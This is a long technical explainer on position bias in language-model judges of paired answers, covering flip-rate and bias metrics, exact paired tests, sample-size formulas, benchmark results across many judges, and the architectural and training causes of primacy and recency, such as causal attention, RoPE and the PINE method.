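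At temperature 0, the share of verdicts against the majority fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to technical causes such as rounding differences in the provider's system. Order effects would also produce it if the answers were shuffled in these trials, as they were in the main experiment.

The paper's evidence of position bias is weak. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, "response A" won the majority in 21 of the 29 pairs (72%), which Yagubyan treats as a preference for the first position. But response A was always GPT-4o-mini's own answer, and response B was always GPT-4o's, so the judge may have preferred its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how often GPT-4o-mini's answer won when it came first with how often it won when it came second.

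### Consistency, fairness and stability

Many papers use other names for these quantities. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines three measures and uses them to show that the position bias of capable judges is not due to chance.

Position consistency is the share of pairs where the same answer wins in both orders. With two answers and no ties, it is 1 − F, or 60% in the example of 100 pairs.

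Preference fairness measures how strongly a judge favours one place, on a scale from −1 (always the first) to 1 (always the second). The formula multiplies the number of flips that favour the second place by their share of all flips, subtracts the same product for the first place, and rescales the result. In the example, this gives 10 × 0.25 − 30 × 0.75 = −20, or −0.20 after rescaling. With two answers and no ties, the score always equals −D, because if r flips favour the second place and p favour the first, the formula before rescaling is (r² − p²) / (r + p), which simplifies to r − p.

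Repetition stability is the share of repeated verdicts that match the most common one, averaged over the prompts. A perfectly stable judge scores 1, but a low score is harder to interpret because it depends on the number of repeats. Shi and colleagues ran each prompt three times, so with only two possible verdicts, at least two of the three had to agree. Even a judge that tossed a coin would average 0.75.

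Ties complicate all of these measures. If a judge picks A in one order and declares a tie in the other, researchers have to decide whether that counts as a flip. For D, a simple solution is to score a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then subtract A's average score when it is shown second from its average score when it is shown first.

For lists of three or more answers, F also depends on which orders the researcher tries. Shi and colleagues use as many orders as there are answers, so that each answer appears in every position once. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* points out that a model can make the same choice under every rotation of a list and still change it when the list is reversed. Adding orders can only increase the number of flips found or leave it unchanged, so a flip rate for a list means little unless the paper also reports which orders were tested.

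### The exact paired test

To test whether a judge leans toward one place, researchers can ignore the pairs with a stable winner, since these give each place one win. If the judge has no overall lean, each flipped pair is equally likely to favour either place, like a fair coin toss. In the example, 30 of the 40 flipped pairs favour the first place. Forty fair coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 0.2% of the time, so the lean is very unlikely to be chance. This is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard method introduced in 1947 for paired yes-or-no data, and pairwiseLLM now uses it.

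The two verdicts on a pair are related, so testing the first-pick rate as if all 200 verdicts were independent can miss a real bias in a fairly consistent judge. An older version of pairwiseLLM's analysis tested it this way. Suppose that only 10 of 100 pairs flip and that nine of them favour the first place. The exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.02. The first place has won 108 of the 200 verdicts, and a test that treats them as independent gives a p-value of about 0.29.

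A large p-value does not show that a judge is free of position bias. If the 10 flips had split six to four, the p-value would be 0.75 and the estimate of D would be 2 points. The approximate 95% confidence interval would run from −4 to 8 points, which includes biases that could decide a close contest. A confidence interval for D is therefore more informative than the p-value. The standard error of the estimate is the square root of (F − D²) / N, where N is the number of pairs. In the example of 100 pairs, the standard error is 6 points, so the interval for D runs from about 8 to 32 points.

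The test also doesn't measure F. A judge whose 40 flips split evenly would have a D of zero and pass the test, even though order decided the winner in 40% of its pairs.

### How many calls it takes

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a D of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. With a split ballot and two evenly matched models, this takes about 3,140 calls, each on a different pair.

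For paired swaps, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which works equally well for two orders of the same pairs:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (F − D²) / D².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If F is 20%, N is 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 620 pairs. Each pair takes two calls, so the total is about 1,240 calls, well under half as many as the split ballot needs. The size of the reduction depends on how consistent the judge is.

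| Design | Pairs | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Paired swaps, F = 10% | about 310 | about 610 |
| Paired swaps, F = 20% | about 620 | about 1,240 |
| Paired swaps, F = 40% | about 1,250 | about 2,500 |
| Paired swaps, F = 50% | about 1,560 | about 3,120 |
| Split ballot | about 3,140 | about 3,140 |

When F reaches about 50%, the two designs need the same number of calls. Paired swaps still need only half as many pairs, which matters when answers are expensive to produce. They also measure F. Researchers who already have verdicts on answers shown in random order can estimate D without new calls, from either the first-pick rate or a regression with an order term.

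Standard sample-size calculators can give the wrong number here because most assume two independent groups. Kotawala shows that a common way of adjusting their output for paired data gives about half the sample needed. In one worked example, adjusting the output of three widely used tools this way gave 515, but the correct sample size was 1,028.

All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent, which is often untrue. The 20 texts in pairwiseLLM's data make 190 pairs, so each text appears in 19 pairs and one unusual text can affect many verdicts. Shaik and colleagues had the same problem with 2,400 comparisons drawn from only 80 questions. They calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole questions instead of single comparisons, which accounts for this dependence and usually gives wider intervals.

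Missing verdicts can also distort F. Shaik and colleagues could use only 1,802 of the 2,400 comparisons, because a comparison counted only if every judge answered in the required format in both orders. If judges break the format more often on difficult pairs, the flip rate among the remaining pairs will be too low.

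## How large order effects are in AI judges

The size of an order effect depends at least as much on the pairs being judged as on the judge. In two tests from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose a different winner when the order was swapped on about 5% of pairs from standard benchmarks and on 66% of pairs of nearly identical stories. The strongest recent judges have almost no order effect on ordinary benchmark pairs, but many cheaper judges still change their choice on a quarter or more of the difficult pairs.

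### Recent judges on two standard benchmarks

The most recent large comparison, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), showed each judge 1,850 pairs of answers in both orders. Of these, 1,500 came from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. The other 350 came from JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can spot the correct answer to hard questions in areas such as maths and coding. The judges had to pick a winner without writing an explanation, and most reasoning models ran at a low effort setting.

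The published counts are enough to calculate both F and D. For the judges selected here, D is in percentage points, and a positive value means the judge favors the first position.

| Judge | F, RewardBench | D, RewardBench | F, JudgeBench | D, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3% | −0.4 | 0.9% | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | +0.7 | 3.1% | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | +2.3 | 5.2% | −1.1 |
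| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.4% | +1.3 | 8.7% | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | +0.8 | 12.9% | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.5% | −1.0 | 22.1% | −15.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4% | +0.8 | 24.6% | −19.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.7% | +5.3 | 26.3% | +20.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.3% | +2.4 | 34.7% | −19.2 |

GPT-6 Astra flipped on 3 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs. When it saw each pair once, it picked the correct answer on 93.1% of them, compared with 71.7% for GPT-4.1 and 66.9% for Qwen3 32B. Order is more likely to affect a judge's choice when the judge can't tell which answer is right. But accuracy doesn't fully predict how often a judge flips. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as accurate as Claude Sonnet 5 (87.4% compared with 88.9%) but flipped more often.

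Chance may explain part of the smaller flip rates. When Li and colleagues repeated requests in the same order, GPT-6 Astra changed none of its 96 verdicts and GPT-5.4 changed 5. GPT-5.4's rate of change was about the same as its flip rate, although the repeats covered only 48 examples, some from a task with no pairs. Order still had some influence on GPT-5.4, because 52 of its 69 RewardBench flips favoured the answer shown first, a split that chance alone would almost never produce.

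Order effects can differ greatly between models from one family. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first-pick rate is from 50% on pairs from MT-Bench. Twice that distance is the size of D, without its direction. The size of D was 0.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 points for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38 points for the small open model Qwen 3 8B. Developers still have a reason to use the weaker judges, because they cost less. In Li and colleagues' tests, a thousand judgments cost about $12 with GPT-6 Astra and about 50 cents with Gemini 3 Flash.

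### Pairs with little to choose between

Lech Mazur (2026) built a benchmark in which a judge compares two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The judge may also decline to pick a winner. *Ingest* (2026), a catalogue entry for the benchmark's files, lists 193 story pairs and 10,422 answers, which works out to 27 judges. The median judge changed its choice when the order was reversed on 45% of the pairs for which it gave decisive verdicts. GPT-5.4, at a high reasoning setting, had the highest rate, 66%. This may not be a complete surprise, since Mazur created the benchmark out of annoyance at how GPT-5.4 handled everyday comparisons.

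The median of 45% is weak evidence of an order effect by itself, because choosing at random would give an F of 50%, and a judge may choose almost at random when two stories are nearly the same. Other results from the benchmark are better evidence. GPT-5.4's 66% is well above the rate expected from random choice. Across all the models, the average first-pick rate was 63%, which corresponds to a D of about 26 points if both orders count equally. Many judges also rated a story higher when it came first, by an average of 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Mistral Large 3 was an outlier in the opposite direction.

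Real choices can produce rates just as high. In a 2025 experiment, Laurito and colleagues had five language models choose between a description written by a person and one written by a language model, for the same product, research paper or film. The models tended to prefer the model-written text, which Laurito and colleagues called "AI-AI bias". Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. Across 27 runs that recorded which position the model chose, the share of items that position decided (F) ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%.

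The lean in these runs went both ways. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first text 92.3% of the time in one run on product descriptions, and GPT-3.5 chose it 10.9% of the time in one run on film summaries. The size of D was around 80 points in both cases. GPT-3.5's first-pick rate was also unstable, at 11% and 49% in two runs of the same comparison on the same day. Its number of unusable replies also varied widely between runs, so a single run of an older model like this may not show how it usually behaves.

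The best recent evidence on more ordinary conversations comes from Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They used 27,734 pairs of answers from three human preference datasets, excluding questions with an objectively correct answer, and showed each pair once in random order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer 61.2% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%. The answer that people had preferred came second almost exactly half the time, so the models didn't favor the second answer because better answers appeared there more often.

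Those rates correspond to a D of about −22, −6 and −4 points. Like any split ballot, the design can only set a minimum for F. F is the sum of the flips toward each place and D is the difference between them, so F is at least the size of D. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would therefore have flipped on at least about 22% of these pairs.

### Quality gaps and length

Shi and colleagues studied what makes a judge's verdicts depend on order. They collected more than 150,000 judgments of answers from about 40 models. The main results cover 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, and an appendix adds seven open models. The questions came from MT-Bench, which has eight tasks such as writing and maths, and from DevBench, which covers software design. Judges compared each model's answer with a fixed reference answer, written by Vicuna-13B for MT-Bench and by a human for DevBench, so the gap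 in quality varied between pairs.

Among the 15 main judges, F on MT-Bench ranged from 18% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43% for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro. F varied more on DevBench, from 11% for Llama 3.3 70B to 77% for Claude 3 Haiku, excluding one judge that mostly failed to give usable answers. These figures may include some changes between a win and a tie.

Shi and colleagues then used regression to see which factors predicted consistency (1 − F) and the direction of the lean. They compared regression models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that is lower for models that fit better but includes a penalty for each variable. If removing a variable raises the AIC a lot, that variable contributed a lot to the fit. The table shows the rise for both benchmarks combined.

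| Variable removed | Rise in AIC, consistency | Rise in AIC, direction |
|---|---|---|
| Which judge | 1,524 | 1,462 |
| Quality gap between the answers | 667 | 230 |
| Which model wrote the answer | 67 | not in final model |
| Task | 51 | 286 |
| Length of the answers | not in final model | 15 |

The choice of judge mattered most, followed by the quality gap, and length mattered far less than either. On MT-Bench alone, the quality gap mattered slightly more for consistency than the judge did (753 against 718).

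However, some of the link between large quality gaps and consistent verdicts follows from how the gap is defined. Shi and colleagues had no independent ratings, so they calculated each model's win rate from the judges' own verdicts, counted every flip as half a win, and defined the quality gap as the win rate's distance from 50%. Flips pull the win rate toward 50%, so if a judge flips on a fraction F of a model's answers, the gap can't exceed (1 − F)/2. If a judge flips on 60% of the answers, for example, the measured gap is at most 20 points, however different the answers really are.

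Other evidence that doesn't have this problem also supports the finding. In the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 flipped far less often when Vicuna's opponent was much weaker. Shaik and colleagues gave four small open judges the same prompt on two benchmarks. F was between 32% and 50% on JudgeBench and between 17% and 38% on MT-Bench. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 40% on JudgeBench and 19% on MT-Bench.

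JudgeBench also shows that a quality gap between two answers reduces order effects only if the judge can detect it. A correct proof is much better than a subtly wrong one, but the two may look equally good to a weak judge. GPT-6 Astra flipped on 0.9% of JudgeBench pairs, while Qwen3 32B flipped on 34.7% of the same pairs. How close two answers are therefore depends partly on the judge, and a test set that is easy for one model may contain many near-ties for another.

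Some judges also flip verdicts they report with high confidence. Li and colleagues asked each judge for the probability that its choice was right. In the original order, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability of 0.9 or more for 40 of the 77 verdicts it later flipped, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for 98 of 152. GPT-6 Astra did so for none of its 23.

The evidence on length comes mostly from short answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 194 tokens (word pieces) per answer on MT-Bench and 446 on JudgeBench. The paper's own benchmark of reports, surveys and stories averages about 9,250. GPT-4o-mini judged the benchmark's creative-writing pairs in both orders and, averaged over the two, agreed with the human preference 51% of the time. A judge that always picked the answer in the same position would score exactly 50%,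 and a judge that guessed would score 50% on average. The averaged score therefore doesn't show whether a judge is favoring a position or guessing, so length may matter more for long documents than Shi and colleagues found.

### Why judges lean in opposite directions

Much of the difference in the direction of order effects comes from the judge. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 favored the first answer by 21 points on JudgeBench, while Gemini 3 Flash favored the second by 19 points on the same pairs with the same instructions. Averaging the two biases would nearly cancel them, yet each judge changed its verdict on about a quarter of the pairs when the order was swapped.

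Two studies from October 2026 found similar contrasts between judges. On a set of news summaries, *BayesJudge* counted 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5's result changed with order. The model chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, of which 68 favoured the second position and 38 the first. The earlier estimate that DeepSeek has almost no position bias therefore refers to its overall preference for one position, and order still changed some of its verdicts.

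*The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts on five levels, from "A much better" (+2) to "B much better" (−2). Suppose a judge gives +1 in one order and +2 after the swap. Half the sum, 1.5, is its preference for the first place, and half the difference, −0.5, is its preference for the answer that was originally first. If the verdicts were only +1 and −1, the average preference for the first place would equal D. With 500 answers per judge, DeepSeek and Qwen models slightly favoured the second place. Nvidia's Nemotron favoured the first, and position dominated its verdicts.

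A judge's lean can also change with the task. Shi and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no lean on MT-Bench but leaned roughly 22 points toward the second answer on DevBench. GPT-4 also had almost no lean on MT-Bench, but it leaned about 13 points toward the first answer on DevBench. The most extreme case was Llama 4 Scout, reported in the appendix, which flipped on 21% of MT-Bench pairs with hardly any lean and on 88% of DevBench pairs, nearly always in favour of the second answer.

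The direction of the bias may depend partly on the overall quality of the options. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) tested several models on résumés and colours, and found that they favoured the first option when all the options were good and later ones when quality was lower. Such a judge could favour the first answer on a benchmark of strong answers and the second on a benchmark of weak ones. Shi and colleagues' regression also points to such an interaction, since the task mattered much more for the direction of the bias than for the judge's consistency.

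### Why headline figures are hard to compare

GPT-5.4's flip rate was 5% on RewardBench pairs, most of which contain a clearly worse answer, and 66% on Mazur's pairs of nearly identical stories. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the pairs. A lack of reasoning effort is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 5% came from a low reasoning setting and the 66% from a high one. The prompts also differed, and no study has varied these features one at a time for GPT-5.4.

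Ties can change F even when the judge is just as sensitive to order. Suppose a judge that must pick a winner flips on 40 of 100 pairs. If it is allowed to declare ties and calls 30 of those 40 pairs a tie in both orders, only 10 flips remain. F falls from 40% to 10% if it is calculated over all pairs, or to 14% if it is calculated over the 70 pairs with a winner. In Mazur's benchmark, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but its coverage was only 55%, so that rate leaves out many of its cases. Shi and colleagues state in their main text that DevBench allowed ties and MT-Bench did not, but their appendix implies the reverse.

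Prompt wording can change a judge's position bias in unexpected ways, so a published figure describes the judge together with its prompt. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, reported in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that telling a model to avoid position bias increased its preference for the second option by over 5 points when the options had labels like (A) and (B). The same instruction had different effects with other labels. In one setup where the model's choices had been more balanced, it chose option A only 26.6% of the time after such an instruction.

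Measured inconsistency is also higher with longer lists. Shi and colleagues had four judges choose the best of three answers, shown in three orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of inconsistent choices rose from 18% with pairs to 33% with three answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 30% to 66%. Part of the rise is expected, because a judge that sees three orders instead of two has more chances to change its choice. Li and colleagues tested JEV with four answers in four rotations, and it chose the same answer every time for 87 of 100 prompts.

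### What order does to a ranking

If a model's answers always come first, its win rate is D/2 higher than its average over both orders, and if they always come second, it is D/2 lower. If two models are equally good and the judge has Claude Sonnet 4.5's D of −22 points, the model whose answers always come second would win about 61% of the comparisons. On the Elo scale that many leaderboards use, this is a false lead of about 80 Elo points. With GPT-6 Astra's order effect on RewardBench, the false lead would be less than 2 Elo points.

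Using both orders equally removes that advantage but leaves the compression toward an even split. If a model wins a share s of the pairs with a stable winner, its average win rate is

(1 − F) × s + F/2.

When s is 80%, raising F from 1% to 40% lowers the win rate from 79.7% to 68% and the Elo lead from about 240 points to about 130.

Compression can change the ranking of the models when F differs between them, as it often does. In the data that Żatuchin reanalysed, removing the items that position decided changed the share of wins for model-written text by 14.5 points on average and by up to 42.4 points. Differences in F can also be mistaken for differences in quality or for a judge's bias against its own text. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 19.5 points less often than it chose other models' descriptions, but position had decided 72% of the comparisons that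 included its own text and only 26% of the others. Among the items it decided by content, it chose its own text 1.9 points more often than the other models' text.

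## Why order changes a language model's verdict

Most language models read in one direction, so the first answer can affect how a judge processes the second, but not the reverse. This makes an order effect possible in nearly every judge, but doesn't determine its direction or size. Which position the judge favours seems to depend on what the model learned in training, and how strongly depends heavily on how difficult the choice is for the model.

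### One-way reading

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers, which it updates through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token, weighting some more than others. In causal attention, each token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it. Developers use this restriction because they train models to predict the next token, and a model with access to later text could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

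In a pairwise prompt, the model's internal representation of the first answer contains no information about the second. Its representation of the second answer can reflect a comparison with the first, such as whether it repeats or contradicts a point. The model gives its verdict last, using both representations. Swapping the answers changes these representations, so the verdict may change too.

In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues (not the team that tested Vicuna in 2023) point out that only two parts of a transformer depend on order: causal attention and position encoding, which marks where each token is. All other operations process each token separately, so any order effect must come from one of these two.

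A model's learned weights determine how it uses that information. Each layer runs many attention "heads" in parallel, all with the same causal restriction but different weights. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 41 open judges and found that switching off a few selected heads reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%. Much of the bias therefore depends on particular heads, although a large share remains when they are switched off.

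### How influence builds up over layers

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, analyzed causal attention before any training. Attention in an untrained model is roughly uniform, so in the first layer the fourth token of a text averages the first four tokens, including itself, with a weight of about one quarter each. In the second layer it averages the same four positions again, but each now contains a share of the tokens before it. The first token is in all four of these positions and the fourth is only in its own, so the first has more influence on the result.

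Real models also have residual connections, which add each layer's output to the token's existing representation instead of replacing it. This preserves part of the token's own content. The table shows how much each token influences the fourth token after two layers, calculated from Chowdhury's equations with half the weight on the residual connection.

| Token | Attention only | With residual connections |
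|---|---|---|
| 1st | 52% | 26% |
| 2nd | 27% | 19% |
| 3rd | 15% | 16% |
| 4th | 6% | 39% |

Attention alone pulls influence toward the start. Residual connections pull it back toward the end, which leaves a U shape with the least influence near the middle. For a long text and H layers of attention alone, the influence of a token a fraction x of the way through, relative to the average token, is

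(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, every token has the same influence. With two layers, a token 10% of the way through the input has 2.3 times the average influence, and one 90% of the way through has about 0.1 times the average.

Chowdhury found the predicted U shape in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, and removing the model's position encoding hardly changed the curve. The trained model kept the overall shape but added sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents, because training had made it respond to places where the content changes.

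Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, applied a similar theory to trained models. They measured how much attention contributes in each layer compared with the residual connection, and used this to predict the influence of every position. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, on a scale where 1 means moving all the influence from one end of the text to the other. When they left residual connections out of the theory, the distance was 0.62. When they strengthened or weakened attention inside six models, primacy and recency moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. Chowdhury objects that the argument is partly circular, because a theory that takes measurements from trained models can't show that the architecture alone produces the profile's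 shape. The evidence for that comes from the results for untrained models.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found that primacy peaked in the early layers of the models it examined, while recency grew steadily with depth until the final layer depended almost entirely on the token just before the prediction. Not every extra layer, then, shifts attention toward the start. These results may still be compatible with the two theories, because the measurements describe individual layers and the theories describe the cumulative effect.

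None of this work tested judging. Both answers in a pairwise prompt lie between the instructions and the verdict, so we can't tell from a U shape which answer has more influence. More influence might not help an answer, since its mistakes could count for more as well as its strengths. Schwarz and Hippler made a similar point about survey options that people think about for longer.

### Position encoding

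Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the numbers representing each token by an angle that depends on its position. As a result, attention between two tokens tends to weaken as the distance between them grows. The second answer is closer to the verdict, so RoPE should favour it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose that causal attention generally favours distant text and RoPE favours nearby text, and that a model's bias reflects the balance between them.

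One of their own comparisons tests this idea fairly directly. They blocked attention between the two answers but left the position encoding in place, which should shift a judge toward the second answer. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, Llama-3 8B had been 14 points more accurate when the correct answer came first. With attention blocked, it was 23 points more accurate when the correct answer came second, as the theory predicts. But Qwen-1.5 7B shifted further toward the first answer. Its advantage for that position grew from 8 points to 17, so the balance of the two forces doesn't explain both models.

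### PINE

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also developed PINE, a method that removes both sources of order information without retraining the model. It makes two changes to how the model processes a prompt.

- **Attention between the answers becomes two-way.** Every token in either answer can draw on the whole of the other. Within each answer, attention stays causal, because a model that lost the order of the words would have only a jumble of them.
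- **The model no longer uses the answers' places in the prompt.** When an answer's tokens draw information from the text, PINE treats that answer as the last one. When later tokens, such as those of the verdict, draw on both answers, PINE puts the one that attracts more attention closer. It calculates that attention without position information and averages it over the answer's length, since a simple total gave longer answers an advantage.

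These calculations don't depend on which answer came first in the prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that the output is therefore the same in both orders, as long as the changes apply to every layer, head and token. This makes F zero by design, apart from any randomness in the output.

They reported that PINE also made most judges more accurate, especially on reasoning, where most gains were 8 to 10 points over a random order. The table shows their results for six of the judges, along with the average of the two fixed orders.

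| Judge | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Average | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 42.8% | 62.3% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |

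A random order should score about the average of the two fixed orders, but for four of these judges it scored below both. The random-order baseline therefore looks too low, which makes PINE look better than it is. Compared with the average of the fixed orders, PINE ranged from 7 points lower for Qwen-1.5 72B to 8 points higher for Qwen-1.5 4B. On RewardBench as a whole, it was within 0.2 points of that average for both Llama-3 models. PINE removes the order effect, but the evidence that it also improves judgment is mixed.

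The table also shows that architecture doesn't determine the direction of the bias. The 4B and 110B models belong to the same family, yet the smaller one favoured the second answer by about 20 points and the larger one favoured the first by 17.

An order-consistent judge can still be inaccurate. An older method called PCW also gives the same output in both orders, by blocking attention between the answers and giving them the same positions. With PCW, Llama-3 8B scored 56.5% on the reasoning set, not far above chance. To compare the answers well, the judge seems to need attention between them, which causal attention allows only from the later answer to the earlier one.

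PINE took about twice as long as ordinary judging, and about eight times as long on a question-answering task with 20 documents. It also needs access to the model's internals, so customers can't use it on a closed model through a company's interface. *RoToR* (2025) notes that PINE's reassigned positions differ from those used in training, which may hurt its performance. *Set-LLM* (2025) instead changes the model's architecture so that order doesn't affect the output.

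### Primacy and recency without attention

Mamba is a language model design with no attention. It reads the text once from start to finish, updating a fixed-size summary at every token. If attention were the only cause of primacy and recency, Mamba should show neither.

Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found both effects in two Mamba models. They gave the models lists of up to 128 short facts, such as "Mike likes Sara", and asked them to complete one. Accuracy was highest for facts near the beginning and end of the list. A simple explanation for recency is that older material fades each time the model updates its summary of the text. Inserting random words before the question weakened the recency effect. Primacy depended on a small number of channels that retained early material for a long time. Blocking the first fact from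 entering those channels sharply reduced the model's recall of it, while blocking it from random channels made little difference.

Causal attention and RoPE are therefore not necessary for primacy and recency. But Mamba, like transformers with causal attention, reads its input in only one direction, and Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, suggest that this matters. They trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 words. A one-way recurrent network, which has no attention layers, developed strong primacy, but T5, a transformer that reads its input in both directions, did not.

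The recall task also mattered. GPT-2 and Llama models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, while those that had to recall only the last few words developed recency. Training on both tasks produced a U shape in the GPT-2 models' accuracy. These are memory tests, whereas a judge compares two answers in its prompt, so the same causes may not affect verdicts in the same way.

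### Training data

The clearest evidence that training data can set the *direction* of a position bias comes from retrievers, models that find documents relevant to a question. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models with varied architectures on Wikipedia articles. They used four versions of the training data, in which the relevant passages were all in the first third of their articles, all in the middle third, all in the last third, or spread evenly across the three.

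After training, all eight models favoured the part of the article where the relevant passage had appeared in the training data, even if they had previously favoured a different part. Training on data with the relevant passages spread evenly across positions reduced their sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models learn position as a shortcut. If the relevant passage is always near the start, a model can do better in training by giving more weight to the start, whatever it contains.

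Judges might learn similar shortcuts from ordinary text. News articles put the main facts first, while people arguing online often reply to a weaker point with a stronger one. But retrievers look for information within one document, whereas judges compare two answers. No equally controlled experiment has traced a general-purpose judge's position bias to its pretraining text.

### Habits attached to labels

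Some apparent position bias may be a preference for the label "A". *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such a preference may come from how often the letter appears in ordinary text.

*GYROval* (2026) describes conflicting findings on whether labels or positions matter more. One group concluded in 2024 that label bias was stronger than position bias. Another found that 43 models favoured "A" even with the options in random order, but if "A" still came first, the models could have been favouring either the label or the position. Labels clearly mattered in one early case, since Claude-v1's preference for the first answer disappeared when Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants.

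Some recent tests point to position rather than labels. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model was asked to choose the best image from a small set for each of 300 prompts. When opaque two-character codes replaced the letter labels, it still chose the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected without a position effect. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more than labels on legal multiple-choice questions, though labels had some effect. The relative size of the two effects probably varies by model and task. PINE's guarantee covers only the order of the answers, so it doesn't rule out label bias, because changing an answer's label from "A" to "B" changes the text itself.

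### Uncertainty

Swapping the order of two answers changes a judge's verdict more often when the answers are close in quality. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino tested this in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025) by taking evidence away. They gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and showed the answers in both orders. In the easiest version, the model also received a passage containing the correct answer, and in the next it received no passage. In the hardest version, the researchers replaced both answers with irrelevant ones and arbitrarily treated one as correct.

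They also used 807 pairs of arguments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Only one argument in each pair had persuaded the original poster. The table gives each model's accuracy when the preferred answer came first minus its accuracy when that answer came second, in percentage points. This difference is roughly D.

| Model | With passage | Without passage | Irrelevant answers | Reddit arguments |
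|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | +9 | +37 | +54 | −35 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +1 | +3 | −18 | −52 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2 | +15 | +35 | −49 |
| Gemini 2 | +2 | −7 | −27 | −30 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1 | −12 | +42 | −64 |

When the models had the passage, order had almost no effect on four of the five. The effect grew when the models had less evidence, though Gemma-3 hardly changed until both answers were irrelevant. Three levels of difficulty are too few to show that this growth is exponential, as Labruna and colleagues describe it. The larger figures are also approximate, because some models gave unusable replies to up to a quarter of the questions.

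Uncertainty increased the bias but did not determine its direction. Phi-4 favoured the second answer when it had no passage, the first when both answers were irrelevant, and the second for the Reddit arguments. All five models favoured the second Reddit argument. Labruna and colleagues suggest this may be because stronger arguments often come later in online discussions, but they did not test this.

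Some evaluation tools don't let the judge write anything. They compare the probabilities of the two verdict labels as its first token and take the more probable one, even if the judge would have started with something else, such as an explanation. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested this method on three small Qwen3 judges in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*. On 924 of the pairs analysed, the judge would have started with something other than a verdict label in at least one order. The forced verdict flipped on 829 of these pairs (89.7%) when the answers were swapped, and on 827 of those 829 the judge picked whichever answer came first.

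When the same judges could write before deciding, F on these pairs fell to 47.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Writing replaced their fixed preference for the first answer with something closer to guessing, but accuracy was near chance with or without it.

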